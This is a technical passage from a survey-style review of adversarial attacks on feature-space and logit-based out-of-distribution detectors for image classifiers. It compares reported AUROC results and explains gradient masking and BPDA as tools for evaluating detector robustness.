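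Using the minimum distance over all classes as the score makes evasion easier, because an input is accepted if it is close enough to any one class. An attacker who needs a specific label can lower the distance to that class throughout the attack, since the score can never exceed that distance. Getting a normal image rejected is harder, because the attacker must move it away from every class.

The full detector also shifts each image before scoring it:

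x̂ = x − ε · sign(∇D(x))

Lee and colleagues compute a separate shifted image for each layer. The shift uses the sign function, which is flat except at zero, so an attacker can't use its derivative to find how the shift depends on the pixels. The attacker can instead leave the shift out of the objective, or recompute it at every step and treat it as a constant.

For a small ε, the shift lowers the distance by about ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, so the distance falls most for images with steep gradients. The shift helps the detector only if it lowers the distance more for normal images than for OOD images.

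### Small changes to photographs

Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) attacked the multi-layer detector in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*. This detector uses logistic regression to turn the weighted layer distances into a probability that the image is in-distribution. They used PGD to raise the logarithm of that probability for OOD images and lower it for in-distribution images. The attack included the fitted layer weights but left out the shift.

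The attack had a perturbation budget of only 1/255 and at most ten steps. The results below are averages over six OOD datasets. GTSRB is a collection of traffic-sign photographs.

| In-distribution data | AUROC before | AUROC after | FPR95 before | FPR95 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 98.29 | 70.45 | 1.31 | 100.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.53 | 32.54 | 31.01 | 89.75 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.85 | 17.92 | 53.75 | 95.79 |

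These figures combine two attacks, because Chen and colleagues altered both the in-distribution and the OOD images. An attacker who can alter only the OOD images would do less damage.

On traffic signs, the detector is useless at the usual threshold, with an FPR95 of 100, although its AUROC is still 70.45. Most altered signs still score lower than most altered OOD images. But about 5% of the signs score higher than practically all of the OOD images, so a threshold that accepts 95% of the signs also accepts practically all of the OOD images.

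Chen and colleagues also tested a detector-unaware attack on the same network, using PGD with a budget of 1/255 to change the classifier's labels. The detector, set to reject 5% of normal images, flagged 7.13% of the altered images on CIFAR-10 and 4.29% on CIFAR-100, both close to its false-alarm rate. Chen and colleagues argue that such images should count as in-distribution because their content has not changed. In the tests by Lorenz and colleagues, with a budget of 8/255, the plain Mahalanobis distance caught about half of the altered CIFAR-10 images. How well the detector catches unaware attacks thus seems to depend partly on how much they change the image.

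### Hiding a wrong label in medical images

Medical classifiers behave differently. Label-changing attacks on them stand out almost perfectly in feature space, even with a budget of 1/256. Yao, He and colleagues (2020), in *A Hierarchical Feature Constraint to Camouflage Medical Adversarial Attacks*, offer an explanation that supports the idea of overshoot. They consider a network with two classes and an attacker who wants class 1. The derivative of the classifier's error with respect to penultimate feature i is

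(1 − p₁)(wᵢ₀ − wᵢ₁)

where p₁ is the probability of class 1, and wᵢ₀ and wᵢ₁ are the weights from feature i to the two logits. The probability changes during the attack, but the weights don't, so the derivative keeps its sign. Every step favours the same direction in feature space, even after the label has changed. The factor 1 − p₁ shrinks as confidence grows, but this does not slow PGD down, since PGD uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient.

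*Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding* (Yao, He and colleagues, 2023) shows that, with more than two classes, the sign is constant only for features whose weight to the target class is at least as large as their weight to any other class. The proofs establish the direction in which the attack pushes features, but not how far the features move or that they leave the normal range.

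How far an attack can move the features depends on the data. In a test with a budget of 1/256, Yao and colleagues tried to raise the average activation of a late layer as much as possible. It rose from 0.375 to 2.048 for photographs of the retina, but only from 0.190 to 0.264 for CIFAR-10. The small rise on CIFAR-10 may be why Chen and colleagues' detector missed label-changing attacks on CIFAR at a similar budget.

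An attacker who can easily push features out of the normal range can also easily bring them back into it. Yao and colleagues fit a mixture of Gaussians to the target class's features at each layer and find the component that best fits the current image. Their attack's objective includes a weighted sum, over all layers, of the squared Mahalanobis distances from the image's features to these components. Each component has its own covariance matrix, so the attacker's distance is not exactly the same as the detector's.

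They tested this on two diagnosis tasks with a ResNet-50. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis detector changed as follows:

| Attack | Retina, without the term | Retina, with it | Chest X-ray, without the term | Chest X-ray, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 99.6 | 6.4 | 100 | 0.0 |
| PGD | 100 | 4.2 | 100 | 0.0 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 99.8 | 33.0 | 100 | 22.4 |

The reported success rates for changing the diagnosis were between 90.9% and 99.5%. Aiming for a whole distribution worked better than copying the features of one guide image. With a randomly chosen guide, the detection AUROC on retinal photographs was still 86.1. Yao and colleagues note that it is hard to match one image at every layer within a small perturbation budget because medical images differ in background and lesions.

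An AUROC of 0.0 means that every altered image lies closer to a class mean than every normal image. A detector could also reject images whose distances are unusually small. Over the training images, the squared distance to the image's own class mean averages the number of features, such as 512 in a layer with 512 features. An attacker can respond by aiming for an ordinary distance instead of the smallest possible one.

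### Noise images with ordinary scores

*An Algorithm for Out-of-Distribution Attack to Neural Network Encoder* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that evades a Mahalanobis detector by changing a random-noise image until its score matches that of a real CIFAR test image. The attack runs for 1,000 steps with an L2 budget of 10, and the result still looks like noise.

They attacked the detector of Lee and colleagues on the 34-layer networks that Lee's group had released. They changed the detector only by averaging the layer distances with equal weights, because a defender normally has no OOD examples for fitting the weights.

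| What the noise image has to match | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, with shift | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, with shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The score | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| The pooled features of all the layers used | 46.7 | 17.9 | 60.4 | 37.7 |

An AUROC of 50 means this attack has fully succeeded, even though other attacks reach much lower values. Each noise image has nearly the same score as the real image it is paired with, so the two groups have nearly the same distribution of scores. No threshold on this score can separate them, and neither can a rule that also rejects small distances.

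Matching the features exactly would also give 50. The values of 46.7 and 60.4 probably come from small matching errors. The attack weights errors in all features equally, but the inverse covariance magnifies those in low-variance directions. In the two-feature example, an error of 0.1 in the second feature changes the squared distance by about 5.

The shift was supposed to help the detector, but Liang and colleagues report that here it gives the noise images smaller distances than the real ones, making them look more normal. They don't say why, but the gradient formula suggests a reason. Two images with the same features have the same value of 2C⁻¹(f(x) − μ), but J depends on the image. If small pixel changes affect the features of a noise image more strongly than those of a real one, a shift of the same size lowers the noise image's distance further.

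The garbage images that Lee and colleagues made in 2018 also looked like noise, yet their detector caught them and the shift was very useful. Several differences between the tests could account for the opposite results:

- **The target distance.** Lee and colleagues searched for the smallest distance to a class mean, where the shift can overshoot. The noise images of Liang and colleagues have ordinary distances, so the shift still has room to lower them.
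- **The layer weights.** The weights that Lee and colleagues normally fit can be negative at some layers. A small distance at such a layer counts as a sign of abnormality, so minimising all the distances could make the final score worse. Equal weights rule this out.
- **The objective.** Lee and colleagues minimised distances that feed into the score, while the successful attack of Liang and colleagues aimed at the score itself. The 2018 paper also gives no number of steps for its search, so the search may simply have been too short.

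No experiment distinguishes between these explanations. But Chen and colleagues included fitted weights in their objective and still defeated the detector on CIFAR, so the weights alone are not a defence.

The L2 budget of 10 is large for a 32-by-32 image, nearly six times the L2 norm of a perturbation that changes every pixel value by 8/255. The large budget matters less for noise than it would for a photograph, because noise has no content to preserve.

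### Large changes that keep the label

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) reverses the usual attack by making a large change to a correctly classified image while keeping its label. The budget becomes a lower limit on the change, so after each step the projection pushes the image outwards if it is still too close to the original. The attack minimises the classifier's error on the original label, so the network stays confident while the image turns into coloured noise.

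The attack starts with in-distribution images and changes them until people can rarely recognise what they show. In a pilot study with five people, recognition of CIFAR-10 images fell from 85% for the originals to 8% for those with the largest changes, which had an L2 norm of about 16. A ResNet-18 still labelled all of them correctly with a confidence close to 1.

Borji set the detectors to reject 5% of unaltered images. The Mahalanobis detector flagged 100% of the altered images at every size of change from 1 to 16, while maximum softmax probability and energy flagged none. The Mahalanobis detector flagged only 70% of images from SVHN, a real OOD dataset, so the altered images were easier for it to detect. The results were almost the same for a ResNet-152 on photographs from ten ImageNet classes.

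This attack does not take the detector into account. Borji then added the Mahalanobis distance to the objective with weight λ and kept the changes at an L2 length of about 12. The table gives percentages for the ResNet-18. Borji fitted the "separate detector" to different images, and the attack did not use it.

| λ | Label kept | Flagged by the attacked detector | Flagged by the separate detector | Flagged by softmax |
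|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.02 | 99 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| 0.05 | 77 | 0 | 0 | 34 |
| 0.1 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 1 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A weight of 0.001 on the squared distance is enough to reduce detection from 100% to 0% without losing any labels. Such a small weight can have this effect because squared distances are in the hundreds even for normal images, while the classifier's error on a confidently labelled image is close to zero.

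With larger weights the attack keeps the label less often, and at λ = 1 it does so at about the chance rate for ten classes. The images still pass the detector. They may have settled near the mean of another class, which the detector would accept because it uses only the distance to the nearest class mean. Adding a softmax check would not help much, because it catches at most 7% of the images at the weights where the attack keeps at least 99% of the labels.

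Borji repeated the test on a ResNet-18 trained on adversarial images, which classified 45% of ordinary PGD images correctly. With a weight of 0.001, the attack again reduced detection from 100% to 0% and kept every label.

The detector was much weaker on a Vision Transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, even against attacks that ignored it. It flagged 1% of the images with the smallest changes, 33% of those with changes of length 5 and 50% of those with changes of length 16. In the adaptive test, it flagged 43% before the attacker took it into account and none at λ = 0.001, where the attack again kept every label. The attacker had less freedom in choosing the weight λ, since at λ = 0.02 the attack kept 66% of the labels, compared with 99% on the ResNet.

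Borji trained this small transformer from scratch, so the result may not hold for large pre-trained ones. It does show that a detector can have a perfect detection rate on one network and a rate under 50% on another.

### A false-alarm rate of 77%

Borji also tested three other feature-distance detectors against the attack on the ResNet-18. One uses a separate covariance matrix for each class, one measures the Mahalanobis distance at an earlier layer, and one uses the cosine similarity to the nearest training features. The table gives the percentage of altered images that each detector flagged.

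| Distances in the attack's objective | Shared covariance | Per-class covariance | Earlier layer | Cosine nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 95 | 100 | 0 |
| Penultimate layer | 0 | 0 | 22 | 0 |
| Both layers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cosine detector fails even when the attacker does not adapt to it, because the altered images keep a high cosine similarity to training images. It flags 5% of normal images and none of the altered ones, so by this measure the altered images look more typical than normal ones.

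The earlier layer still caught 22% when the attacker considered only the penultimate layer, but this protection disappeared once the attacker added the earlier layer's distance to the objective.

At first, the per-class detector flagged 100% of the adapted images at every λ, but this doesn't show that it resisted the attack, because Borji had set its threshold on the same images used to fit its covariance matrices. Fitting makes the distances of those images too small, especially when each matrix has many entries to estimate from few images. A symmetric matrix for 512 features has 131,328 separate entries. New normal images have larger distances, so they exceed the threshold and are flagged too.

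The detector falsely flagged 77% of unaltered images that had not been used to fit it. It had caught the attack because it rejected most images of any kind. With a threshold that rejected about 5% of new normal images, it flagged none of the images adapted to evade it. A claim that a detector withstands an attack therefore needs a false-alarm rate measured on separate data.

Borji concludes that adaptive attacks can evade feature-distance detectors in general. The experiments support this for the Mahalanobis variants, but the nearest-neighbour detector missed the images even before the attack was adapted, so its result does not show whether adaptation helped. The changes to the images were also about seven times the length of a change of 8/255 to every pixel value. The results of Chen and colleagues are better evidence for small changes to photographs.

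### What the attacker needs to know

Borji's test with a separate detector suggests that keeping the class means and covariance matrix secret gives little protection. An attacker can estimate similar values from other images of the same kind and evade the real detector just as well. But the attacker in that test still had the network's weights, which determine J.

Yao and colleagues removed that advantage in their medical tests. Their attacker knew the network's architecture but not its weights, and had a perturbation budget of 4/256. On retinal photographs, adding the distance term lowered the detector's AUROC from 100 to 9.1 for a ResNet-50 and from 89.6 to 18.2 for a VGG-16, an older type of convolutional network. It also reduced how often the attack changed the diagnosis by about 15 percentage points, to 68.2% and 73.2% respectively.

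This may be close to the best case for such an attacker, because medical features are unusually easy to move. Borji's unadapted images transferred less well. A VGG-11 kept the original label for 50% of the images made for the ResNet-18 with a minimum change of 12, and the Vision Transformer kept it for 25%. Keeping the weights secret can therefore make an attack less reliable, mainly because the attacker loses control of the label.

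## Do feature-space scores outlast logit-based scores under the same attack?

Logit-based scores appear much weaker than feature distances under attacks that don't target the detector. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026), PGD with a budget of 8/255 left the Mahalanobis distance with an AUROC of 88 and maximum softmax probability with 2.3, though the paper describes such evidence as weak. The attack was harder on maximum softmax probability because pushing an image towards a confident wrong label also raises that score, but does nothing to lower the Mahalanobis distance.

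*Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2022) measured how much an attack's target matters for OpenMax, which scores images using recalibrated logits. On a classifier trained to resist attacks, OpenMax had an AUROC of 82.7 on unaltered images. Altering CIFAR-10 images to change their predicted labels lowered the AUROC only to 81.3, while altering them to raise the detector's score lowered it to 54.4.

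A fair comparison therefore requires attacking each score separately with the same budget. In such tests, feature-space scores usually keep a higher AUROC than logit-based scores when the attacker disguises OOD images as normal. The gap is much smaller than 86 points, and logit-based scores can have the higher AUROC when the attacker tries to get normal images rejected.

### A Vision Transformer and a budget of 1/255

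In 2022, Fort compared feature-space and logit-based scores on a large Vision Transformer pre-trained on a big photograph collection and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. Fort used 128 CIFAR-10 images as the OOD data and altered them separately to attack each score. With pixel changes of at most 1/255, AUROC fell from 94.28 to 27.48 for maximum softmax probability, from 97.98 to 41.33 for the Mahalanobis distance, and from 97.11 to 71.84 for the relative Mahalanobis distance.

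With a sample of 128 images, these values have a standard error of roughly 2 to 3 points, so chance does not explain the differences. The plain distance ends about 14 points above softmax, but it was already nearly 4 points above before the attack. The relative distance ends 44 points above softmax.

The attack was light, however. It took 30 steps, each moving every pixel value by 0.0003, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction of the gradient's sign. Fort recorded each image's score and largest pixel change along the way, then interpolated linearly to estimate the score at a change of 1/255, rather than fixing a budget beforehand.

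Since 1/255 is about 0.0039, a pixel value that always moves in the same direction reaches that limit in 13 steps. The enlarged images had 442,368 values each, and some of these almost certainly moved that way, so the results at 1/255 describe an attack of about 13 steps. Any pixel value whose gradient changed sign during those steps had not yet reached the limit. PGD would have held the values that had reached it in place and continued optimizing the others.

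For this reason the results are only upper limits on robustness. They prove that an attacker can bring the relative distance down to 71.84, but a better attack with the same budget might bring it much lower. The limit may also be looser for one score than for the other. If 13 steps achieve nearly all of the possible reduction against softmax but only half of it against the relative distance, the true gap is well below 44 points.

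The survey *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024) omits this caution when it credits Fort with showing that the relative distance "can be used as a robust OOD detector". Fort recommended it only as a partial fix that takes little compute, and expected safety-critical uses to need stronger measures.

Fort's other tests also show that the lead of the relative distance over the plain one depends on the set-up:

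| OOD data and image size | Plain, before | Plain, after | Relative, before | Relative, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 384 × 384 | 97.98 | 41.33 | 97.11 | 71.84 |
| CIFAR-10, 224 × 224 | 97.72 | 56.14 | 96.92 | 69.82 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | 97.98 | 93.11 | 97.11 | 90.13 |
| SVHN, 384 × 384 | 99.40 | 34.47 | 97.19 | 43.22 |

CIFAR images are 32 pixels wide, and the network needs larger ones. In most of the tests, Fort enlarged the images before attacking them, which gave the attacker 144 times as many values to change. In the 32 × 32 row, the attacker could change only the original pixels. The same budget then did little damage to either distance. The plain distance did 3 points better, but that difference means little with only 32 test images. An attacker who submits a small image file is also limited to changing the original pixels.

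Fort also averaged the scores of two transformers and attacked the average. With the plain distance, the networks fell to 56.14 and 54.94 alone and to 68.67 as a pair. With the relative distance, they fell to 69.82 and 68.53 alone, and the pair fell from 97.69 to 78.64. (The paper prints this last drop as 9.05 points, but it is 19.05.) The pair probably scored higher under attack because one set of pixel changes has to lower both networks' distances. Fort did not try pairs of softmax scores, so the gain from averaging may not be specific to feature-space scores.

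### Do the two terms of the relative distance weaken its gradient?

The relative distance subtracts D₀, the distance to a single Gaussian for all classes. If μ₀ and C₀ are the mean and covariance of that Gaussian, the gradient is

∇R(x) = 2 Jᵀ [ C⁻¹(f(x) − μⱼ) − C₀⁻¹(f(x) − μ₀) ]

The two terms in the brackets partly cancel. In the earlier example with two features, the variances within a class were 4 and 0.04, the image's offset from its class mean was (2, 1), and the gradient with respect to the features was (1, 50). Suppose the second feature has the same mean in every class. Its overall variance is then also 0.04, and it contributes 50 to both terms. Suppose also that the first feature has an overall variance of 20 and that the image lies 6 from the overall mean. The gradient becomes

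(1 − 2 · 6 / 20, 50 − 50) = (0.4, 0)

The relative distance lacks the steep direction that made the plain distance easy to lower. But a small gradient does not protect a detector by itself, because the attack uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient. The relative scores also lie closer together, so a smaller change is enough to fool the detector. One of Fort's airplane images started with a plain distance of about 2,800 and a relative distance of about 300, and the attack lowered the relative distance to about −50.

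Cancellation could still help the detector in two ways, though both are inferences that Fort's experiments do not test. First, the attacker has to change the features that separate the classes, which may take larger pixel changes. That would make the detector truly robust at small budgets. Second, what remains after the cancellation may change sign from one step to the next for many pixels, so that the steps partly undo each other. That would only slow the attack, and more steps would overcome it. Running the attack for several hundred steps at 1/255 would show which explanation is right.

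### Larger budgets and the opposite attack

Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested larger budgets, also on a Vision Transformer. They used 10 steps of PGD from one random starting point and averaged the results over eight OOD datasets. The AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as in-distribution data were:

| Score | No attack | OOD altered, 4/255 | OOD altered, 8/255 | In-distribution altered, 4/255 | In-distribution altered, 8/255 |
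|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 97.5 | 28.0 | 17.2 | 57.8 | 44.8 |
| OpenMax | 98.4 | 35.5 | 29.1 | 33.9 | 34.6 |
| Mahalanobis | 99.5 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 26.0 | 13.6 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 95.1 | 49.3 | 44.6 | 52.6 | 42.7 |

When the attacker disguises OOD images, both distances keep a clear lead over the logit-based scores, but even at 4/255 they are close to guessing. The relative distance no longer beats the plain one, except when CIFAR-100 is the in-distribution data. There it leads by 37.1 to 32.7 at 4/255, far less than the 30-point lead Fort found at 1/255. The two studies use different OOD datasets, so they are not directly comparable, but these results provide no evidence that the large lead survives a larger perturbation budget.

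When the attacker instead tries to get normal images rejected, the plain distance becomes the worst of the four scores. At 8/255 it falls to 13.6, compared with 44.8 for softmax. The attacker has to move a normal image away from every class, but because all classes share a covariance matrix, a step along a direction of small variance can raise the distance to all of them at once. In the relative distance, such a step also raises D₀, so the increase largely cancels. That would explain why the relative distance falls only to 42.7, and it supports the idea that the cancellation removes a real weakness, at least against this attack.

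If the attacker alters both groups of images, every score's AUROC on this network falls to 4.3 or below at both budgets. Azizmalayeri and colleagues consider this setting less realistic than altering only one group.

Some of these results suggest that 10 steps were too few. A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so the best possible attack can't do worse with it. Yet the AUROC of OpenMax rose from 33.9 to 34.6 when the budget for altering in-distribution images doubled. On CIFAR-100, doubling the budget lowered the relative distance by only 1 point when the attacker altered OOD images, and by 0.1 for in-distribution images. The steps were also coarse. At a budget of 8/255, each step was 2/255, twice the whole budget at which Fort compared the scores.

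Azizmalayeri and colleagues checked that more steps made little difference, but on networks trained to resist attacks. For a Vision Transformer with TinyImageNet as in-distribution data, they used 100 steps at 4/255. With altered OOD images, softmax scored 4.0, OpenMax 3.1, the plain distance 20.8 and the relative distance 25.0. The distances therefore kept a lead of about 17 to 22 points under a more thorough attack, but with scores this low, altered OOD images usually look more normal to the detectors than real in-distribution images.

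The ranking of the scores is also inconsistent when results are averaged over this transformer and five kinds of network trained with outliers, adversarial images or both. With OOD images altered at 8/255, the plain distance beat softmax by 50.0 to 43.9 on CIFAR-10 and by 45.6 to 25.8 on CIFAR-100. OpenMax, which is logit-based, did best on CIFAR-10 with 53.2 but scored below the plain distance on CIFAR-100, with 34.2.

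### Distances to decision boundaries

More recent figures come from the undefended baselines that Stoica and colleagues measured in 2026 to test a smoothing defence. They attacked each score through its own gradient for 40 steps on ordinary ResNet-18 classifiers. Besides softmax and energy, they included generalised entropy, which measures how spread out the softmax probabilities are, and fDBD, which estimates how far an image's features lie from the boundaries between classes. OOD images tend to lie closer to these boundaries. On CIFAR-10, with OOD images altered to look normal, the AUROCs were:

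| Score | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 57.81 | 25.06 | 3.76 |
| Energy | 55.20 | 22.85 | 3.24 |
| Generalised entropy | 56.93 | 24.07 | 3.51 |
| fDBD | 69.51 | 43.52 | 17.86 |

fDBD leads the other three scores in AUROC by about 12 to 14 points at 2/255, 18 to 21 at 4/255 and 14 at 8/255. It looks less useful at a fixed threshold, where its FPR95 was 79% at 2/255, compared with 93% or 94% for the others, and 96% at 4/255, compared with 99%. A defender who has to choose a threshold therefore gains almost nothing from fDBD at 4/255, although its AUROC lead is largest there.

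On CIFAR-100 the lead is smaller, at 4 to 8 points for 2/255, 7 to 9 for 4/255 and 5 to 6 for 8/255. The opposite attack again changes the order. When Stoica and colleagues altered normal CIFAR-100 images at 8/255, softmax fell to 18.46, fDBD to 11.03, generalised entropy to 3.69 and energy to 2.11.

It is also debatable how much fDBD says about feature distances in general. For a linear output layer, the distance from f(x) to the boundary between classes i and j is

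|zᵢ − zⱼ| / ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖

fDBD divides a difference between logits by a constant of the network, then by the distance of the features from the mean of the training features. Only the second division adds information beyond the logits. This makes fDBD a hybrid of logit-based and feature-space scores, and its results do not carry over to Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour scores.

### What a fair comparison needs

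Each score needs an attack with a suitable loss, and Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025), in *HALO*, show what happens otherwise. They trained a classifier on adversarial images and compared seven scores on it, using 40 steps of PGD at 8/255. To disguise OOD images, the attack raised

log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) − (1/K) Σⱼ zⱼ

where K is the number of classes. This makes the softmax probabilities less uniform. The first term is also the negative of the energy at a temperature of 1, so the loss suits both softmax and energy. It has no direct connection to the relative Mahalanobis distance, and Lyons Keenan and colleagues warn that it may overstate the robustness of such scores.

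| Score | No attack | OOD altered | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 89.87 | 78.52 | 11.35 |
| Energy | 91.12 | 79.96 | 11.16 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 83.23 | 74.39 | 8.84 |

The attack never targeted the relative distance, so losing the fewest points does not show that it is the most robust. Even with this advantage, it ends below the other two. Lyons Keenan and colleagues did not run a better attack because this one had already shown the score to be vulnerable. That is enough to judge whether the score is safe, but not to settle the ranking.

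Attacks on logit-based scores can also fail because of a poorly chosen loss. An attacker who tries to lower the largest softmax probability of a normal image may get stuck where two classes tie at about 50%, because lowering one raises the other. A loss that pulls all the probabilities towards the same value avoids this. Such ties might explain why the softmax score was more robust than energy and generalised entropy when Stoica and colleagues altered normal CIFAR-100 images, though they did not test this.

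The attack must use the same number of steps against every score, and enough that adding more no longer lowers the AUROC. When Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested a network trained on adversarial images, going from 5 to 40 steps lowered the average from 80.15 to 79.59, and 120 steps lowered it only to 79.56. A detector that Azizmalayeri and colleagues built needed about 50 steps, while 10 were enough for two others, so each combination of network and score has to be checked separately.

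Restarts guard against a bad starting point. The attacker runs PGD from several random points within the budget and keeps, for each image, the result that fools the detector most. AutoAttack goes further by combining four different attacks. Azizmalayeri and colleagues used it only on their own detector, where it lowered the AUROC from 86.2 to 86.1 with altered OOD images, so PGD with 100 steps had evidently come close to the limit. But this detector was a separately trained network, not a distance, so the result is only weak evidence about Mahalanobis scores.

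The budget should also apply to the pixels that the attacker controls, as Fort's test with small images shows, and the results should cover both directions of attack. Scoring every set of altered images with every detector is an easy further check. If images made to fool softmax lower the relative distance more than images made to lower it directly, the direct attack was too weak.

No study described here meets all these conditions for the main kinds of score. Fort and Azizmalayeri et al. attacked Mahalanobis and logit-based scores directly, but used few steps in most tests. Stoica et al. used more steps but left out the Mahalanobis distance. None of them attacked a nearest-neighbour score, so how it ranks is unknown.

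## Which parts of these detectors lack a usable gradient, and what replaces it?

Fort attacked the plain Mahalanobis distance with unmodified PGD, which works because the distance has a useful gradient at almost every image. The full Mahalanobis detector contains an operation whose gradient is zero, and nearest-neighbour and Gram-matrix detectors contain operations whose gradients are zero, infinite or misleading. An attacker can still search for images that evade these detectors, but needs a substitute for those gradients.

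### Kinks, steps and blow-ups

The distance to the closest class changes slope abruptly wherever two classes tie for closest, and the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour does so wherever two stored vectors swap places in the ranking. The gradient exists everywhere else, and at a tie the software uses one of the slopes.

Clipping also produces kinks in a Gram-matrix detector, where a correlation's deviation is zero within the range seen in training and grows outside it. The gradient is zero inside the range, but this doesn't hinder an attacker who is disguising an OOD image, because correlations inside the range need no further change. It can hinder an attacker who wants a normal image rejected, since most of that image's correlations start inside the range.

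Suppose a detector counts how many of an input's 50 nearest neighbours belong to the predicted class. This count is a step function, which stays flat and then jumps. If the count is 40, a tiny pixel change almost always leaves it at 40, so the gradient is zero and gives no direction for a PGD step.

A step function blocks a gradient-based attack completely only if the whole score passes through it. A Gram-matrix detector chooses its reference ranges by the predicted class, which is a step, but the deviations from those ranges still have a gradient. Similarly, the full Mahalanobis detector shifts the image to x − ε · sign(∇D(x)). The sign function is a step, but the gradient can still pass through the x term.

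Operations such as roots can make a gradient blow up. The slope of √u is 1 / (2√u), which is 0.5 at u = 1, 50 at u = 0.0001 and infinite at zero. The Gram-matrix score of Sastry and Oore contains such roots. Rounding errors can also spoil a gradient that would be well behaved in exact arithmetic. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* describes a defence that computed log(exp(y)), which equals y but had a numerically unstable gradient. Attacks broke the defence once that operation was removed.

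| Detector | Operation | Obstacle | Gradient of the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | Minimum over classes | Kink | Exists except at ties |
| Mahalanobis, full version | Sign in the shift before scoring | Step | Zero almost everywhere |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | Choice of the k-th neighbour | Kink | Exists except at ties, but can mislead |
| Deep k-nearest neighbours | Counting neighbours' labels | Step | Zero almost everywhere |
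| Gram matrices | Clipping at the training range | Kink | Zero inside the range |
| Gram matrices | Choice of ranges by predicted class | Step | Zero almost everywhere |
| Gram matrices | Roots | Blow-up | Infinite at zero |
| Maximum softmax probability | Maximum over classes | Kink | Exists except at ties |
| ODIN | Sign in the shift before scoring | Step | Zero almost everywhere |
| Energy | None | None | Exists everywhere |

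In the table, feature-space scores aren't consistently harder to differentiate than logit-based ones. ODIN uses only the network's outputs but has the same step as the full Mahalanobis detector, and the plain Mahalanobis distance is about as easy to differentiate as maximum softmax probability.

### Why a missing gradient is weak protection

Gradient masking means that a defence gives an attacker no useful gradient to follow. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) argued that masking protects against one way of searching for adversarial images, but that such images may still exist.

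Whether an evading image exists depends only on the score's values within the perturbation budget. If a defender rounds the Mahalanobis distance to three decimal places, the gradient becomes zero almost everywhere and ordinary PGD fails, but nearly every image that passed the detector before still passes.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of these completely and one partially. They also listed signs that an attack has failed because of masking:

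- A single-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- An attack without access to gradients does better than one with full access.
- An attack with an unlimited budget doesn't always succeed.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial images that the gradient attack misses.
- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

The retrained classifier that Sehwag and colleagues attacked in 2019 showed the third sign. But a defence without these signs isn't necessarily safe. To rule out evasion, a defender would need to prove a bound on the score that holds for every perturbation within the attack budget.

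A detector can have a gradient that is useless to an attacker, as with local intrinsic dimensionality, the neighbour-based method that Lee and colleagues used for comparison. The method's developers added its score to an attack that could change the image by any amount, and reported a success rate of 0%. According to Athalye and colleagues, the attack failed because the gradient describes distances to the image's current neighbours, while a successful attack may have to move the image towards different ones.

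Athalye and colleagues then left the detector out of the objective and made images that the classifier mislabelled with high confidence. Within a budget of 0.015, or about 4/255, these images lowered the classifier's accuracy to 2%, and the detector accepted 97% of them, compared with 98% of unmodified images. The detector-aware attack had failed because its objective was hard to optimise, even though images that evaded the detector were easy to find.

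### The true function forward, a stand-in backward

Athalye and colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) to attack defences with missing or incorrect gradients. The attacker computes the image's score with the true detector. When working backwards from the score to the pixels, the attacker replaces the derivative of any operation that lacks a usable gradient with that of a similar smooth function.

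Suppose a detector rounds a feature u to the nearest whole number r and computes the score (r − 1)². If u is 2.6, then r is 3 and the score is 4. The true gradient with respect to u is 2(3 − 1) · 0 = 0, because rounding has zero slope there. If the attacker uses g(u) = u as a stand-in for rounding when computing the gradient, that slope becomes 1 and the gradient becomes 4. The attacker therefore lowers u, and once it falls below 2.5, r becomes 2 and the true score drops to 1.

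Treating the shift in the full Mahalanobis detector as a constant is an example of backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), in which the original image x replaces the shifted one in the backward pass.

One of the broken defences, thermometer encoding, turned each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 became 1111110000. An earlier attack designed for this encoding left the classifier 50% accurate at a budget of 0.031, about 8/255. Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump from zero to one with a ramp in the backward pass, which reduced the accuracy to 0% at that budget and to 1% at about half of it.

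The attacker keeps the true function in the forward pass so that the rest of the computation uses the values the detector actually produces. Using the stand-in in both the forward and backward passes would mean attacking a different detector. Athalye and colleagues found that this was completely ineffective against one defence and, against another, many times less effective than using the stand-in only in the backward pass.

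BPDA often needs more steps than ordinary PGD, because each step is only approximately right. Athalye and colleagues don't count this extra computation as robustness. A defence that takes ten seconds to fool is no more robust than one that takes one second.

The method can also fail if the stand-in is a poor match. Against Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with the closest one that an image generator can produce, BPDA lowered accuracy only to 55%. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to the defence's imperfect search for the closest image. They also showed that the generator can itself produce misclassified images, so a perfect search would not have made the defence safe.

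### Choosing a replacement

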